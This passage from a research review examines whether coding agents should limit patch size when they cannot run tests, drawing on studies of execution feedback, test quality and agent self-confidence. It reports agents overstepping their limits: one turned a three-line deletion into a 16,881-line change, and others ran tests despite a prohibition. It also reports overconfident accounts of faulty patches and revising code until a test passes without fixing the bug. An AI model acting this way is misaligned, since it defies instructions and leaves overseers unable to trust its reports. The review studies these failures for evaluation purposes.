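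Agents also differ in how well they handle larger tasks. Yan and Kjolstad divided the tasks into four groups by the length of the description. From the third group to the fourth, which had the longest descriptions, Codex 5.5's success rate fell from 66% to 38%, while Claude 4.7's rose from 58% to 74%. Description length is only a rough measure of how much code a task requires, because a longer description may also give the agent more help. Still, this suggests that a size limit suited to one agent could needlessly restrict another.

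### When the task requires a large fix

*MobileDev-Bench* (Fakorede, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring how large a fix needs to be. It collected 407 issues from 19 mobile apps and grouped them by the size of the fix the developers had merged. The median fix changed 93 lines in five files. These fixes may be somewhat larger than necessary, because developers sometimes tidy up nearby code as well.

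Four models received selected code for each issue and returned a patch, with no terminal to run it in. They solved between 14.3% and 16.1% of the issues when the developers' fix was ten lines or shorter, at most 1.5% when it was 51 to 100 lines, and none when it was longer than 500 lines. They also solved none of the 195 issues whose fixes changed six or more files.

The models' patches averaged 8.5 to 12.7 lines, almost always in a single file, while the developers' fixes averaged 334.6 lines in 12.9 files. On most of the large tasks, the models must have left out nearly all of the necessary work. They did not fail because they wrote too much, so a line limit could not have prevented those failures.

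In another run, the models received the full text of the files the developers had changed, instead of snippets from a search. All four then wrote much longer patches.

| Model | Average lines changed, given snippets | Average lines changed, given whole files | Issues solved, given snippets | Issues solved, given whole files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.5 | 71.1 | 17 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.2 | 37.6 | 13 | 18 |
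| Qwen3-Coder | 12.7 | 57.1 | 13 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7 | 115.5 | 13 | 8 |

Qwen3-Coder and Gemini 2.5 Flash each failed ten issues when given whole files that they had solved when given only snippets. One issue was in the email app Thunderbird, where the correct fix was to add a single line that cleared a log. Qwen3-Coder wrote only that line when given a snippet. When given the whole file, it also moved a similar line from one function to another, and this unnecessary edit made the tests fail.

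However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote patches eight times as long and solved six more issues. Both runs used the same tasks, but each model was given snippets in one and whole files in the other. With snippets, it also produced several patches and submitted the best-ranked one, while with whole files it produced only one. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the change in results came from patch length.

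### Why maintainers merge fewer large pull requests

Agents' pull requests that maintainers don't merge also tend to be slightly larger than the ones they do. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) compared merged and unmerged pull requests among 33,596 by five agents. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one changes more lines about 58% of the time and fewer lines about 42% of the time, with any ties split evenly. For the number of files, the split is 55% to 45%. These figures reflect the size of what the agent submitted, whether or not the task required a change that large.

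The effect of size looks even smaller in the same study's statistical model. Ehsani and colleagues write that each extra line lowers the odds of a merge by about 1%, but their reported coefficient implies a drop of only 0.3% for 1,000 extra lines. Each extra failed automated check lowers the odds by about 15%. The model compares pull requests with the same number of failed checks, so its estimate for size leaves out any harm large changes do by causing checks to fail.

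The mix of agents could explain some of the overall difference. Codex wrote 65% of these pull requests and had the highest merge rate, and Haque and colleagues found that its changes had the smallest median size of the five agents. But the mix can't explain all of the difference. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes an analysis by Destefanis and colleagues in which maintainers merged larger changes less often for every agent.

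An unmerged pull request is not necessarily wrong, either. Ehsani and colleagues read 562 of them to find out why they had not been merged. No person had meaningfully engaged with 228, and another 142 duplicated other work. Only 133 had a problem with the code, and in 99 of those a build or test had failed. One maintainer objected to the amount of reading: "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs."

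That complaint suggests how larger changes could do more harm even if agents made no more mistakes per line in them. Farrag cites a 2015 study by Bosu and colleagues, which found that a smaller share of review comments was useful when a change touched more files. Milanese and colleagues found that tests also covered a smaller share of the new lines in larger changes. A large patch may therefore contain more mistakes in total, and reviewers and tests may miss a larger share of them.

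### Refactoring that nobody asked for

A limit on the size of changes is easiest to defend when it removes only optional changes. Refactoring, or restructuring code without altering what it does, is a common example. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to delete three lines of unused code and produced 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files.

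To see whether extra refactoring does harm, researchers analysed 3,691 patches for 128 issues in Java projects. The patches came from three agent systems using 12 models, the newest from early 2025. None of the issues was mainly a request for refactoring, but a detection tool found refactoring in 21.4% of the agents' patches and 36.7% of the developers' own fixes.

Tian and colleagues then compared patches with and without refactoring, adjusting for task difficulty, the model, the agent system, and the number of lines and files changed. Patches with refactoring had 0.42 times the odds of compiling. If half of the patches without refactoring compiled, about 30% of otherwise similar patches with refactoring would compile. Because the comparison adjusts for length, it suggests that the kind of edit matters as well as the number of lines.

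There was no significant link with resolving the issue (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no difference). Many of the patches that failed to compile may have been wrong anyway, which could explain the lack of a link even though a Java patch that doesn't compile can't pass any tests.

The overall figures also combine opposite effects. Patches that refactored whole methods, for instance by adding a parameter or moving part of a method into a new one, had less than a quarter of the odds of compiling and of resolving the issue. Patches that removed something, such as a parameter, had 2.5 times the odds of compiling and 4.6 times the odds of resolving the issue. Only 114 patches included removals, so the estimates for removals are imprecise, and some of the removals may have been part of the correct fix.

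One task in jackson-databind, a Java data-processing library, required a version of an existing method that accepted one more input. The 22 successful patches added a new version and left the old one alone. A failed patch added the input to the existing method instead, and the project no longer compiled. The failed approach could easily take fewer lines, so a line limit might even encourage it. A rule against altering existing methods would have been more useful here than a line limit.

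Some of this refactoring was necessary, because a fix can require restructuring that was not explicitly requested. Tian and colleagues had two models classify each refactoring. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified 46% as unnecessary, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%. Each model then revised patches that had not resolved their issues, removing the refactorings it had labeled unnecessary and repairing those it had labeled necessary but unsafe. The share of patches that compiled rose from 19.7% to 29.6% with DeepSeek and from 18.9% to 47.0% with Gemini. After revision, only 6 of DeepSeek's 476 patches and 16 of Gemini's 370 passed all the tests.

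This is more direct evidence than a comparison of different patches, since each patch is its own baseline. But the models repaired code as well as removing it, and any second attempt might have fixed some of the compilation errors. Few issues were newly solved, which suggests that unnecessary refactoring was rarely the only problem.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varies both the size of an agent's patches and the checks available to it. TensorBench comes close to the situation the proposal addresses, with large changes and an instruction not to run the tests. But every agent received the same instruction, and none had a size limit. Experiments that make an agent write less on the same task can separate the effect of size from that of difficulty, but they don't show whether a size limit matters more when checks are weak.

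To find out, researchers could have one agent attempt the same tasks both with the project's tests and without any way to run code. In each case, the agent would work both with and without an instruction to change only what the request requires. Researchers would then use tests hidden from the agent, along with human reviewers, to evaluate every patch that had passed the checks available to the agent. They would need to record unfinished work separately from faulty work, because otherwise an agent could appear safer just by doing less.

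Suppose the instruction reduces the share of attempts that end in a faulty patch from 10% to 9% with tests, and from 30% to 15% without them. Agents would then have good reason to be stricter about size when they cannot check their work. If the instruction instead halved the share in both conditions, it would still prevent more faults without tests, but agents would have little reason to relax it when they had tests, so they should keep to the required changes everywhere.

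The experiment would need about 200 attempts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the first case. The total of 800 attempts is less than half the number of runs Jarmak reports. Choosing the tasks would be harder. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks with reliable reference fixes, but Fakorede and colleagues calculate that those fixes average only 14.3 lines. The experiment would also need tasks that require hundreds of lines, because a limit could prevent the most mistakes on those tasks but also block the most useful work.

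## How much does running the code help an agent?

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varied whether agents could run code while fixing bugs, but not how much code they could change. The proposal to limit unchecked changes is appealing partly because of the idea that an agent makes far more mistakes without execution feedback (the errors, logs and test results from running code).

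Agents run a lot of code when they can. Lin and colleagues analysed 7,745 public traces (step-by-step records) of attempts at SWE-bench tasks by four agent systems using 12 models. The agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average, ranging from twice for mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 to 18.7 times for OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet. Test runs passed more often late in an attempt than early on, which is consistent with the agents getting closer to a working patch. But the traces can't show whether the agents would have reached one without running tests.

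### Taking execution away

In a controlled comparison, three agents each attempted 200 tasks under five conditions, for a total of 3,000 attempts. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older and much weaker model. In the strictest condition, the prompt prohibited tests and project scripts, and the software the project depends on was missing, but the agent could still read every file and run simple Python commands. Two other conditions limited the agent to one test run and three test runs, respectively. A fourth allowed unlimited runs but reminded the agent of their cost, and the last had no restrictions.

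| Agent and benchmark (100 tasks each) | Prohibited | One run | Three runs | Cost reminder | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 61% | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 67% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 68% | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 72% | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 14% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 17% | 11% | 13% | 14% |

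The two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, solved an average of only 1.25 percentage points more tasks with unrestricted execution than with none. None of the differences was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two conditions are equal. Lin and colleagues therefore also ran equivalence tests, which ruled out a difference of more than five points only for Codex on Verified. Claude Code solved nine Verified tasks only with execution and six only without it. Those counts are compatible with execution causing anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 11.

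Pooling the four commercial comparisons narrows the range. In 400 pairs of attempts, the agent succeeded only with execution in 21 and only without it in 16, so running the code plausibly changes the success rate by −2 to +4 percentage points. The true range is somewhat wider because both agents attempted the same tasks and the two benchmarks overlap. A large benefit on tasks like these is unlikely, but a gain of a few points is quite possible.

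The agents did not fully obey the prohibition. Claude Code tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task and got a usable result about 0.4 times. The researchers therefore repeated the Verified tasks with its test commands blocked, and it solved 63, compared with 67 when unrestricted. It followed the budgets even less closely, attempting more than six runs per task when its budget was one, so the middle columns of the table are weak evidence about the effect of limiting runs.

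When Claude Code was not allowed to run code, it used 56% to 62% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and took 48% to 54% less time. Codex used at most 14% fewer tokens. Prohibiting execution would also remove the need to maintain a working test environment for each project.

In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) took away agents' usual editing and search tools and left them only a tool for running code. Success rates changed by less than three points, while costs fell by up to 25% in some settings and may have risen in another. Since the agents could run code in every condition, the study compares sets of tools and doesn't measure how much running code helps.

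### Small repairs in familiar projects

The tasks that Lin and colleagues used suit an agent that cannot run code. Fixes in SWE-bench Verified are usually short, and the projects are popular ones such as Django and SymPy, which models have probably seen often in training. Claude Code produced identical patches with and without execution on 24% of tasks, and Codex on 1%. This is evidence against word-for-word recall of the developers' fixes, but a model could still benefit from what it learned about Django in training, an advantage it would not have with a company's private billing code.

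Lin and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-Coder's training ended before Verified was released, and that execution made little difference to that model either. But Verified is a selection from an older benchmark, and developers had already published the fixes, so the model may have seen some of them.

The researchers also checked whether execution helps more with larger fixes. In the Verified sample, 62 tasks needed a change in one place, 25 in two or three places, and 13 in four or more. With execution, Claude Code's success rate was 6.5 points higher in the first group and 8 points higher in the second. In the third, it solved six tasks without execution and only three with it. Codex showed a small benefit in the first group and none in the others. The researchers suggest that test output may crowd out other information an agent needs for a complicated fix, but 13 tasks are too few to tell,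 and certainly too few to predict what would happen with a 400-line restructuring.

### Why the test runs changed so little

Running code before editing it can help an agent find the fault, but Claude Code rarely needed that help. On the tasks it solved both with and without running code, it edited at least one of the right files about 97% of the time either way. Only 49% of its test runs before the first edit gave a usable clue, such as an error message containing a file name. Most of the others failed because of the environment or printed something uninformative.

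Running code after an edit can show that the patch is wrong, but the agents' tests seldom did. Among unsuccessful tasks where the agent ran tests after editing, at least one run passed in 81% (65 of 80) for Claude Code and 100% (52 of 52) for Codex. The 81% is approximate, because Claude Code failed only 69 tasks with unrestricted execution, so the 80 must include some that it solved. A single passing run was also easy to achieve, because Lin and colleagues counted any script that finished without an error, even if it checked nothing.

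Many tests that agents write check very little. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that, on tasks Claude Opus 4.5 solved, its test files contained about 20 statements that printed a value and five that compared a value with an expected one. Printing a value helps only if the agent notices when it is wrong, such as a tax of $1.49 that should be $1.50.

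Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four models on all 500 Verified tasks. When asked to write new test files, GPT-5.2 did so on nearly every task, up from 2.4%, but still solved 359. It solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved. Gemini 3 Pro, given the same instruction, solved five fewer tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 were told not to write tests and solved 13 and nine fewer. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the results for Kimi and DeepSeek don't rule out a loss of about six percentage points. All four models could still run the projects' existing tests.

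*Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose tests missed a fault in its code. The agent wrote a function to recognize library items that aren't books and tested it on "DVD" and "Audiobook" but not on "dvd", which the function failed to recognize. Another agent spent 14 steps trying to set up a test for Ansible, a tool for managing computers, then gave up and submitted its patch untested. The patch had one wrong condition and passed only two of five hidden tests.

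Their own system, DeskCheck, wrote the same first patch for Ansible but traced it step by step without running anything. The trace showed that an expected error would not occur, and the system corrected the condition. On 731 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, DeskCheck solved 65.3% with the model MiniMax-M3, compared with 54.7% for a standard agent with the same model. DeskCheck also runs tests at the end, so this result doesn't show that tracing can replace execution. An agent without a test environment could still try tracing, besides making its patch smaller.

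### Tests aimed at the right behaviour

Execution helped much more when agents could run a test of the exact behaviour they had to fix. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair agent that Meta built on its Llama models. The agent solved 28.5% of 123 real test failures without feedback, and 43.9% when it could run the failing tests after each edit. Its success was also judged by those tests. An agent given a customer's complaint in ordinary language has no such test unless someone writes one. The Llama models were also weaker than those in Claude Code and Codex, which may explain part of the larger gain.

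A test that the agent didn't write can partly fill the gap. In *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), one agent reads the issue and the original code and writes a test without seeing any patch. The surrounding software confirms that the test fails on the original code, then locks the test against changes. A second agent writes a patch and can revise it up to five times in response to the test.

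In one Django task, the first patch checked a value's type only if the value was not empty, so it did not check empty lists. The frozen test used an empty list and failed, and the agent corrected the condition. If one agent had written both the patch and the test, it might have overlooked empty lists in both.

Tao and colleagues gave the same repair agent, based on Qwen3.5-35B, tests from several sources. They called a test successful if it failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix.

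| Source of the frozen tests | Successful tests | Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained for this role | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's held-back tests | – | 69.4% |

The agent did worse with bad tests than with no tests, because it revised its patches to meet mistaken requirements. Good tests helped, but even the benchmark's own tests added only 8.2 points. After the researchers trained the repair agent as well as the test writer, the agent solved 68.3% of tasks without frozen tests and 72.6% with the trained test writer's tests. The extra test writing and revision took more computation, which an agent might have used in other ways.

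Good tests could help more on harder tasks, but generated tests provided little of that gain. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 solved 61.6% of tasks without frozen tests, 62.3% with tests it generated itself, and 73.4% with the benchmark's tests. Tao and colleagues think a generated test may miss some of the behaviours these broader tasks require, because it targets only one. A test like this would have the same problem with a large patch.

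An agent also has to know which existing tests to run. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, built a tool that works out which tests depend on which files and saves the result as a text file. After editing, the agent looks up the relevant tests and runs them. On 100 Verified tasks with a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, the agent's patches broke 1.82% of previously working tests with the tool (155 of 8,536) and 6.08% without it (562 of 9,245). With the tool, the agent also produced fewer patches (74 instead of 86) and solved fewer tasks (29 instead of 31).

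Two tasks account for nearly all of that improvement. In one, the ordinary agent's patch broke all 322 tests, while the patch made with TDAD broke 12. In the other, the ordinary patch broke all 80 tests, and the agent with TDAD submitted nothing. Without these two tasks, the rates are 1.8% and 1.7%. The number of patches that broke at least one test also barely changed, from 26 to 25. TDAD may help an agent avoid rare, severe failures, but these results give little reason to think it prevents ordinary ones.

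The agent avoided one of the two disasters by submitting no patch, which is the smallest possible change. Alonso and colleagues attribute the extra empty patches to the agent's caution where the map showed a high risk. But in a second trial, with a different model and 25 tasks, the agent produced more patches with TDAD than without it (17 compared with 10) and broke no tests either way.

### Feedback from compilers and type checkers

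A project without tests may still have a compiler or a type checker, which is often much easier to run than the whole program. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) gave 16 models 699 small programming tasks in C. Each model did the tasks once without a compiler and once with up to five attempts per task, using the compiler's error messages. With the compiler, the share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. A small version of Qwen 3 gained the most, rising from 18.0% to 97.4%, while Llama 3.3 70B rose from 92.0% to 99.9%.

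Getting a program to compile did not usually make it correct. The researchers inspected every model's programs for three of the tasks, 48 written with the compiler and 48 without. With the compiler, the number of incorrect programs fell from 26 to 14, but fully correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. Most of the improved programs compiled but did only part of the job.

The gains are smaller for agents working in existing projects. When Meta's repair agent could not run the tests, it solved 34.1% of its test failures with feedback from static analysis, which looks for errors without running the code, and 28.5% without it. When the agent could run the tests, adding static analysis brought no further gain, as it solved 42.3% with static analysis and 43.9% without it.

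Type errors cause some patch failures in Python, which doesn't enforce types before a program runs. *PAGENT* (2025) describes a tool that works out which types a faulty patch should use and then revises the patch. The tool repaired 29 of 127 failed patches with type-related errors. The other 98 still failed, so either the tool inferred the wrong types or the patches had other faults.

Limited evidence from one company suggests that type checking matters more for weaker models. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) covers a codebase with both Python and TypeScript, which has a built-in type checker. When the company switched from a cloud model to a local one, the share of commits (saved changes) that fixed earlier work rose from 48.4% to 86.8% in Python but only from 41.7% to 63.3% in TypeScript. The TypeScript compiler may have caught mistakes before the agent saved them.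 But the company probably used the two languages for different jobs, and the gap between them was not statistically significant before or after the switch.

### Improving a patch and deciding whether to trust it

Running code can help an agent improve a patch, and it can help someone decide whether to rely on the result. The success rates in these experiments measure only the improvement. An attempt counts as a failure whether it ends with a visibly failing test or a hidden defect, although a company would probably release only the patch with the hidden defect.

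Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 65 are correct, and it can't repair the other 35 even after a test fails. Running the tests then leaves its success rate at 65%. But if 20 of the faulty patches fail the tests and all the correct ones pass, a company that accepts only passing patches gets 65 correct patches and 15 faulty ones. About 81% of the patches it accepts are then correct, and the company knows which 20 need more work.

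More generally, let *p* be the share of patches that are correct and *d*, as before, the chance that the tests catch a faulty one. If the tests never reject a correct patch, the share of accepted patches that are correct is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

This share rises with *d* even if the agent learns nothing from the tests and *p* stays the same.

The agent's own tests may provide very little of this benefit. If 81% of faulty patches pass them, a rough estimate based on the figure for Claude Code, then *d* is 0.19 and the share of correct patches rises only from 65% to 70%. If every faulty patch passes, as with Codex, the share stays at 65%. Independently written tests would probably catch more faulty patches, although two agents can misread an issue in the same way.

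A test is weaker evidence that a patch works if the agent also used that test to revise the patch. An agent that keeps revising until a test passes may find a patch that passes without fixing the problem, as sometimes happened in the experiment on machine-written tests that Wu and colleagues discuss. A company could guard against this by keeping some tests hidden from the agent and running them only on the finished patch.

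The quality of the tests therefore matters more to the proposal than whether the agent can run them. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, Claude Code failed 36.5% of tasks without execution and 34.5% with it. A rule that allowed larger patches whenever the agent could run code would relax the limit for work that was almost as likely to be wrong. A graded limit based on *d* avoids that mistake, as long as the estimate of *d* reflects what the tests would catch.

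The results also weaken one argument for keeping unchecked patches small. On short repairs in familiar projects, a capable agent does not seem to make many more mistakes when it cannot run the code. The better argument is that about a third of Claude Code's patches were wrong whether or not it could run the code. Without a good check, a reviewer has to find those patches by reading, unless the agent's own confidence can help identify them.

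## Can an agent judge its own unchecked work?

If an agent could identify which of its unchecked patches were likely to be wrong, it could keep those patches small or send them to a reviewer, and make the others as long as the task required. To do this, it needs confidence estimates that are higher for correct patches than for wrong ones, as well as accurate on average. If an agent gets 65% of its patches right and states 65% confidence in every one, its estimates are accurate on average, but a reviewer still has to read all the patches to find the wrong ones.

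### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. To measure it, researchers usually sort the estimates into groups of similar confidence, often ten, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its patches that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

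calibration error = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |*a* − *q*|,

where *n* is the number of patches in a group, *N* is the total number of patches, *a* is the share of the group that was correct, and *q* is the group's average confidence.

The Brier score is the average of (*q* − *o*)² over all patches, with no grouping. Here *q* is the confidence in a single patch, and *o* is 1 if the patch is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower values are better for both measures.

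Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate correct patches from incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose three agents each write ten patches, of which five are correct.

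| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in every patch | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 50% in every patch | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% in the correct patches, 80% in the incorrect ones | 0.45 | 0.325 | 1 |

The agent that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but a company can't use its confidence to decide which patches to limit, because it is the same for every patch. The agent that says 90% or 80% has the worst calibration error, yet a company could restrict every bad patch by setting a tight size limit whenever the agent's confidence is below 85%. A variable size limit therefore depends mainly on discrimination, the agent's ability to give good patches higher confidence than bad ones.

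### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The tasks required changes averaging 107 lines in about four files, much larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27%.

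A separate agent running the same model then estimated the probability of success. It could read and search the project but could not run the code, so it was in much the same position as an agent with no usable tests. Before the work, it saw only the task and the project. During the work, it saw the attempt so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch and judged whether it was correct. Another version of this last step prompted the agent to look for bugs before estimating.

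| Time of estimate | GPT: average estimate | GPT: AUROC | Gemini: average estimate | Gemini: AUROC | Claude: average estimate | Claude: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 0.62 | 99% | 0.53 | 64% | 0.64 |
| 25% through | 67% | 0.53 | 87% | 0.49 | 58% | 0.62 |
| 50% through | 63% | 0.51 | 80% | 0.64 | 37% | 0.52 |
| 75% through | 47% | 0.53 | 67% | 0.64 | 17% | 0.52 |
| Afterwards | 73% | 0.58 | 77% | 0.51 | 61% | 0.55 |
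| Afterwards, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 62% | 0.57 | 47% | 0.64 |

After seeing the finished patches, the agents predicted success rates of 73%, 77% and 61%, more than twice the actual rates. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36. An agent that predicted its actual average success rate for every task would have scored about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

Most of the mistakes were overestimates of the chance of success. Across all the methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were at least 70%, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

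GPT and Claude became less confident as they worked, by about the same amount whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on tasks it solved (46 percentage points) than on tasks it failed (38). An agent that cut back its patch whenever its confidence dropped would therefore cut good work at least as often as bad.

Asking the models to look for bugs made their estimates more accurate. Calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini. In one example, a patch for OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue, failed, apparently because it changed too little. It added a single line so that searches would fetch a missing identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, having noticed that another function would still leave the identifier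 out of the results.

For GPT, however, looking for bugs lowered confidence by 11 points in correct patches and 12 points in incorrect ones, so it made the agent less confident overall but no better at telling the two apart. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points in incorrect patches and 5 in correct ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, but neither difference was statistically significant. Looking for bugs also cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

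The AUROC values are imprecise because each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks. For estimates made after the work, the 95% confidence interval is 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. When Claude looked for bugs, its interval was 0.51 to 0.76, so it probably did better than chance. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after an ordinary review, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The results rule out GPT or Claude being excellent at telling solved tasks from unsolved ones after an ordinary review, but their estimates may still be moderately useful.

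### What weak discrimination means for patch size

A company can correct overconfidence without changing the agent. Platt scaling fits a two-parameter curve that converts the agent's stated confidence into the success rate observed on past tasks. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when the model looked for bugs instead.

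But the curve leaves the patches in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.58. Suppose the agent writes 100 unchecked patches, of which 65 are wrong, and applies a tighter size limit to the half it trusts least. If the scores for correct and incorrect patches are normally distributed with equal spread, that half would contain about 35 of the 65 bad patches. A random half would contain 32 or 33. With an AUROC of 0.90, the least trusted half would contain about 46.

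Rescaled confidence is still useful for setting a general limit. An agent that learns it succeeds on 35% of such tasks, rather than 73%, has good reason to be stricter about all of its unchecked work, but it can't tell which patches deserve the strictest treatment. The number of changed lines may be about as informative as confidence. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, it separated merged from unmerged pull requests about as well as GPT's confidence separated correct from incorrect patches.

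Combining estimates might help. Taking the higher of the estimates made before and after the work gave an AUROC of 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, but only 0.51 for Gemini. The researchers tried this and two other combinations on the same 100 tasks, so the gain may not hold on new ones.

The three models were usually wrong even when they agreed. Before the work began, they made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of tasks, and those shared predictions were right 13% of the time. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

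### Current agents and their own mistakes

Newer models solve many more tasks, but they still have trouble recognising their failures. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. The developers' own changes for a chain add up to about 8,200 lines, or roughly 410 per request. The agents started each request from the code they had left after the previous one, and nobody told them whether their earlier work had passed the hidden tests.

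The agents completed an average of 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. They usually submitted work once their own tests passed, even if those tests had missed a mistake. In a separate experiment, five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, judged finished implementations without knowing who had written them. They were right 53% of the time. This figure covers yes-or-no verdicts. Finer confidence scores might contain some useful information, but the result gives little reason to expect much.

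Missed mistakes also made later work worse. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 96.5% of requests when no earlier request in the chain had failed, and on 78.1% when at least three had. Some of this gap may arise because chains with several failures contain harder requests. But when Cuadron and Gupta compared the same requests on broken code and on the developers' code, agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the broken code. If an agent splits a 400-line job into ten 40-line patches to stay under a limit, and gets the second patch wrong without noticing, the eight later patches may depend on the mistake.

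Chain completion rose from 51% to 59% when the researchers sent agents a brief message that verification had failed and allowed them one repair. The message didn't need to explain the fault, though agents repaired more of their mistakes when it named the failing test. But the repairs also raised by 3 to 9 points the share of chains in which a previously working test broke.

An agent's own tests are weak evidence that its work is correct. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which features develop over several stages, compares attempts at the same stage. Of the attempts that ended with the agent's own tests passing, 52.9% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of those that ended with the agent's own tests failing. Of the 713 stages where the agent's own tests passed but the previous stage had failed, only 24.5% were correct.

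Passing a test is stronger evidence that a patch is correct when the agent runs the right tests, but the patch can still be wrong. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) covers 893 attempts in which the model Qwen3.6-27B passed a test it had chosen to run. When that test was in the same file or module as the benchmark's hidden tests, 72% of the patches were correct, compared with 60% when the agent ran other tests from the project.

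### Looking for doubt in particular lines

A single confidence score for a 400-line patch doesn't show which lines are wrong. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) tried to estimate the probability that each line was wrong. GPT-4o and the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote solutions to programming problems, and hidden tests identified the failures. Stronger models then looked for the smallest repair that passed the tests, and the researchers counted each line the repair changed as wrong.

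They compared several sources of confidence. The simplest was the probability that the model had assigned to the least likely token in the line. They also had the model write five more solutions and checked how much of each line appeared in them. In addition, they asked the model for its confidence in each line and trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal representations of the code.

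The table shows their results for GPT-4o's lines. The skill score measures how much the Brier score improves, after rescaling, over always stating the average rate, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. The last two columns cover RepoCod, a set of functions from popular GitHub projects and the most realistic of the four problem sets.

| Source of confidence | AUROC, all problems | Skill score, all problems | AUROC, RepoCod | Skill score, RepoCod |
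|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely token | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Five more solutions | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Asking about each line | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Small probe | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

Asking the model to judge its own code worked fairly well on short exercises but poorly on real projects. The probe also did worse on RepoCod, and for that test the researchers had trained it only on the other problems. Writing several solutions worked best on RepoCod and needs no access to the model's internals, but the model has to write the code several times.

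These scores probably overstate how well an agent could find the bad lines within one patch. The AUROC compares lines from different programs, so a method can score well by recognising difficult problems, even if it can't rank the lines inside a single solution. The RepoCod labels are also rough. In 84 of GPT-4o's 149 repaired failures, the stronger models found no repair, so the researchers compared GPT-4o's code with the project's original function instead. Those comparisons marked an average of 64% of the tokens as wrong, but some of those tokens may have been acceptable code that the developers had written differently.

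### Could an agent drop the doubtful part?

Even if a warning about a line is reliable, deleting the line may not be the right response. In one of Gros and Devanbu's examples, the only error was a wrong comparison sign in a function that rearranges the digits of a number. The line needed correcting, because the function would not work without it. Likewise, if an agent doubted the line that rounds the tax in the billing function and left it out, the cent would go missing again. A person could check the line against the tax rules instead.

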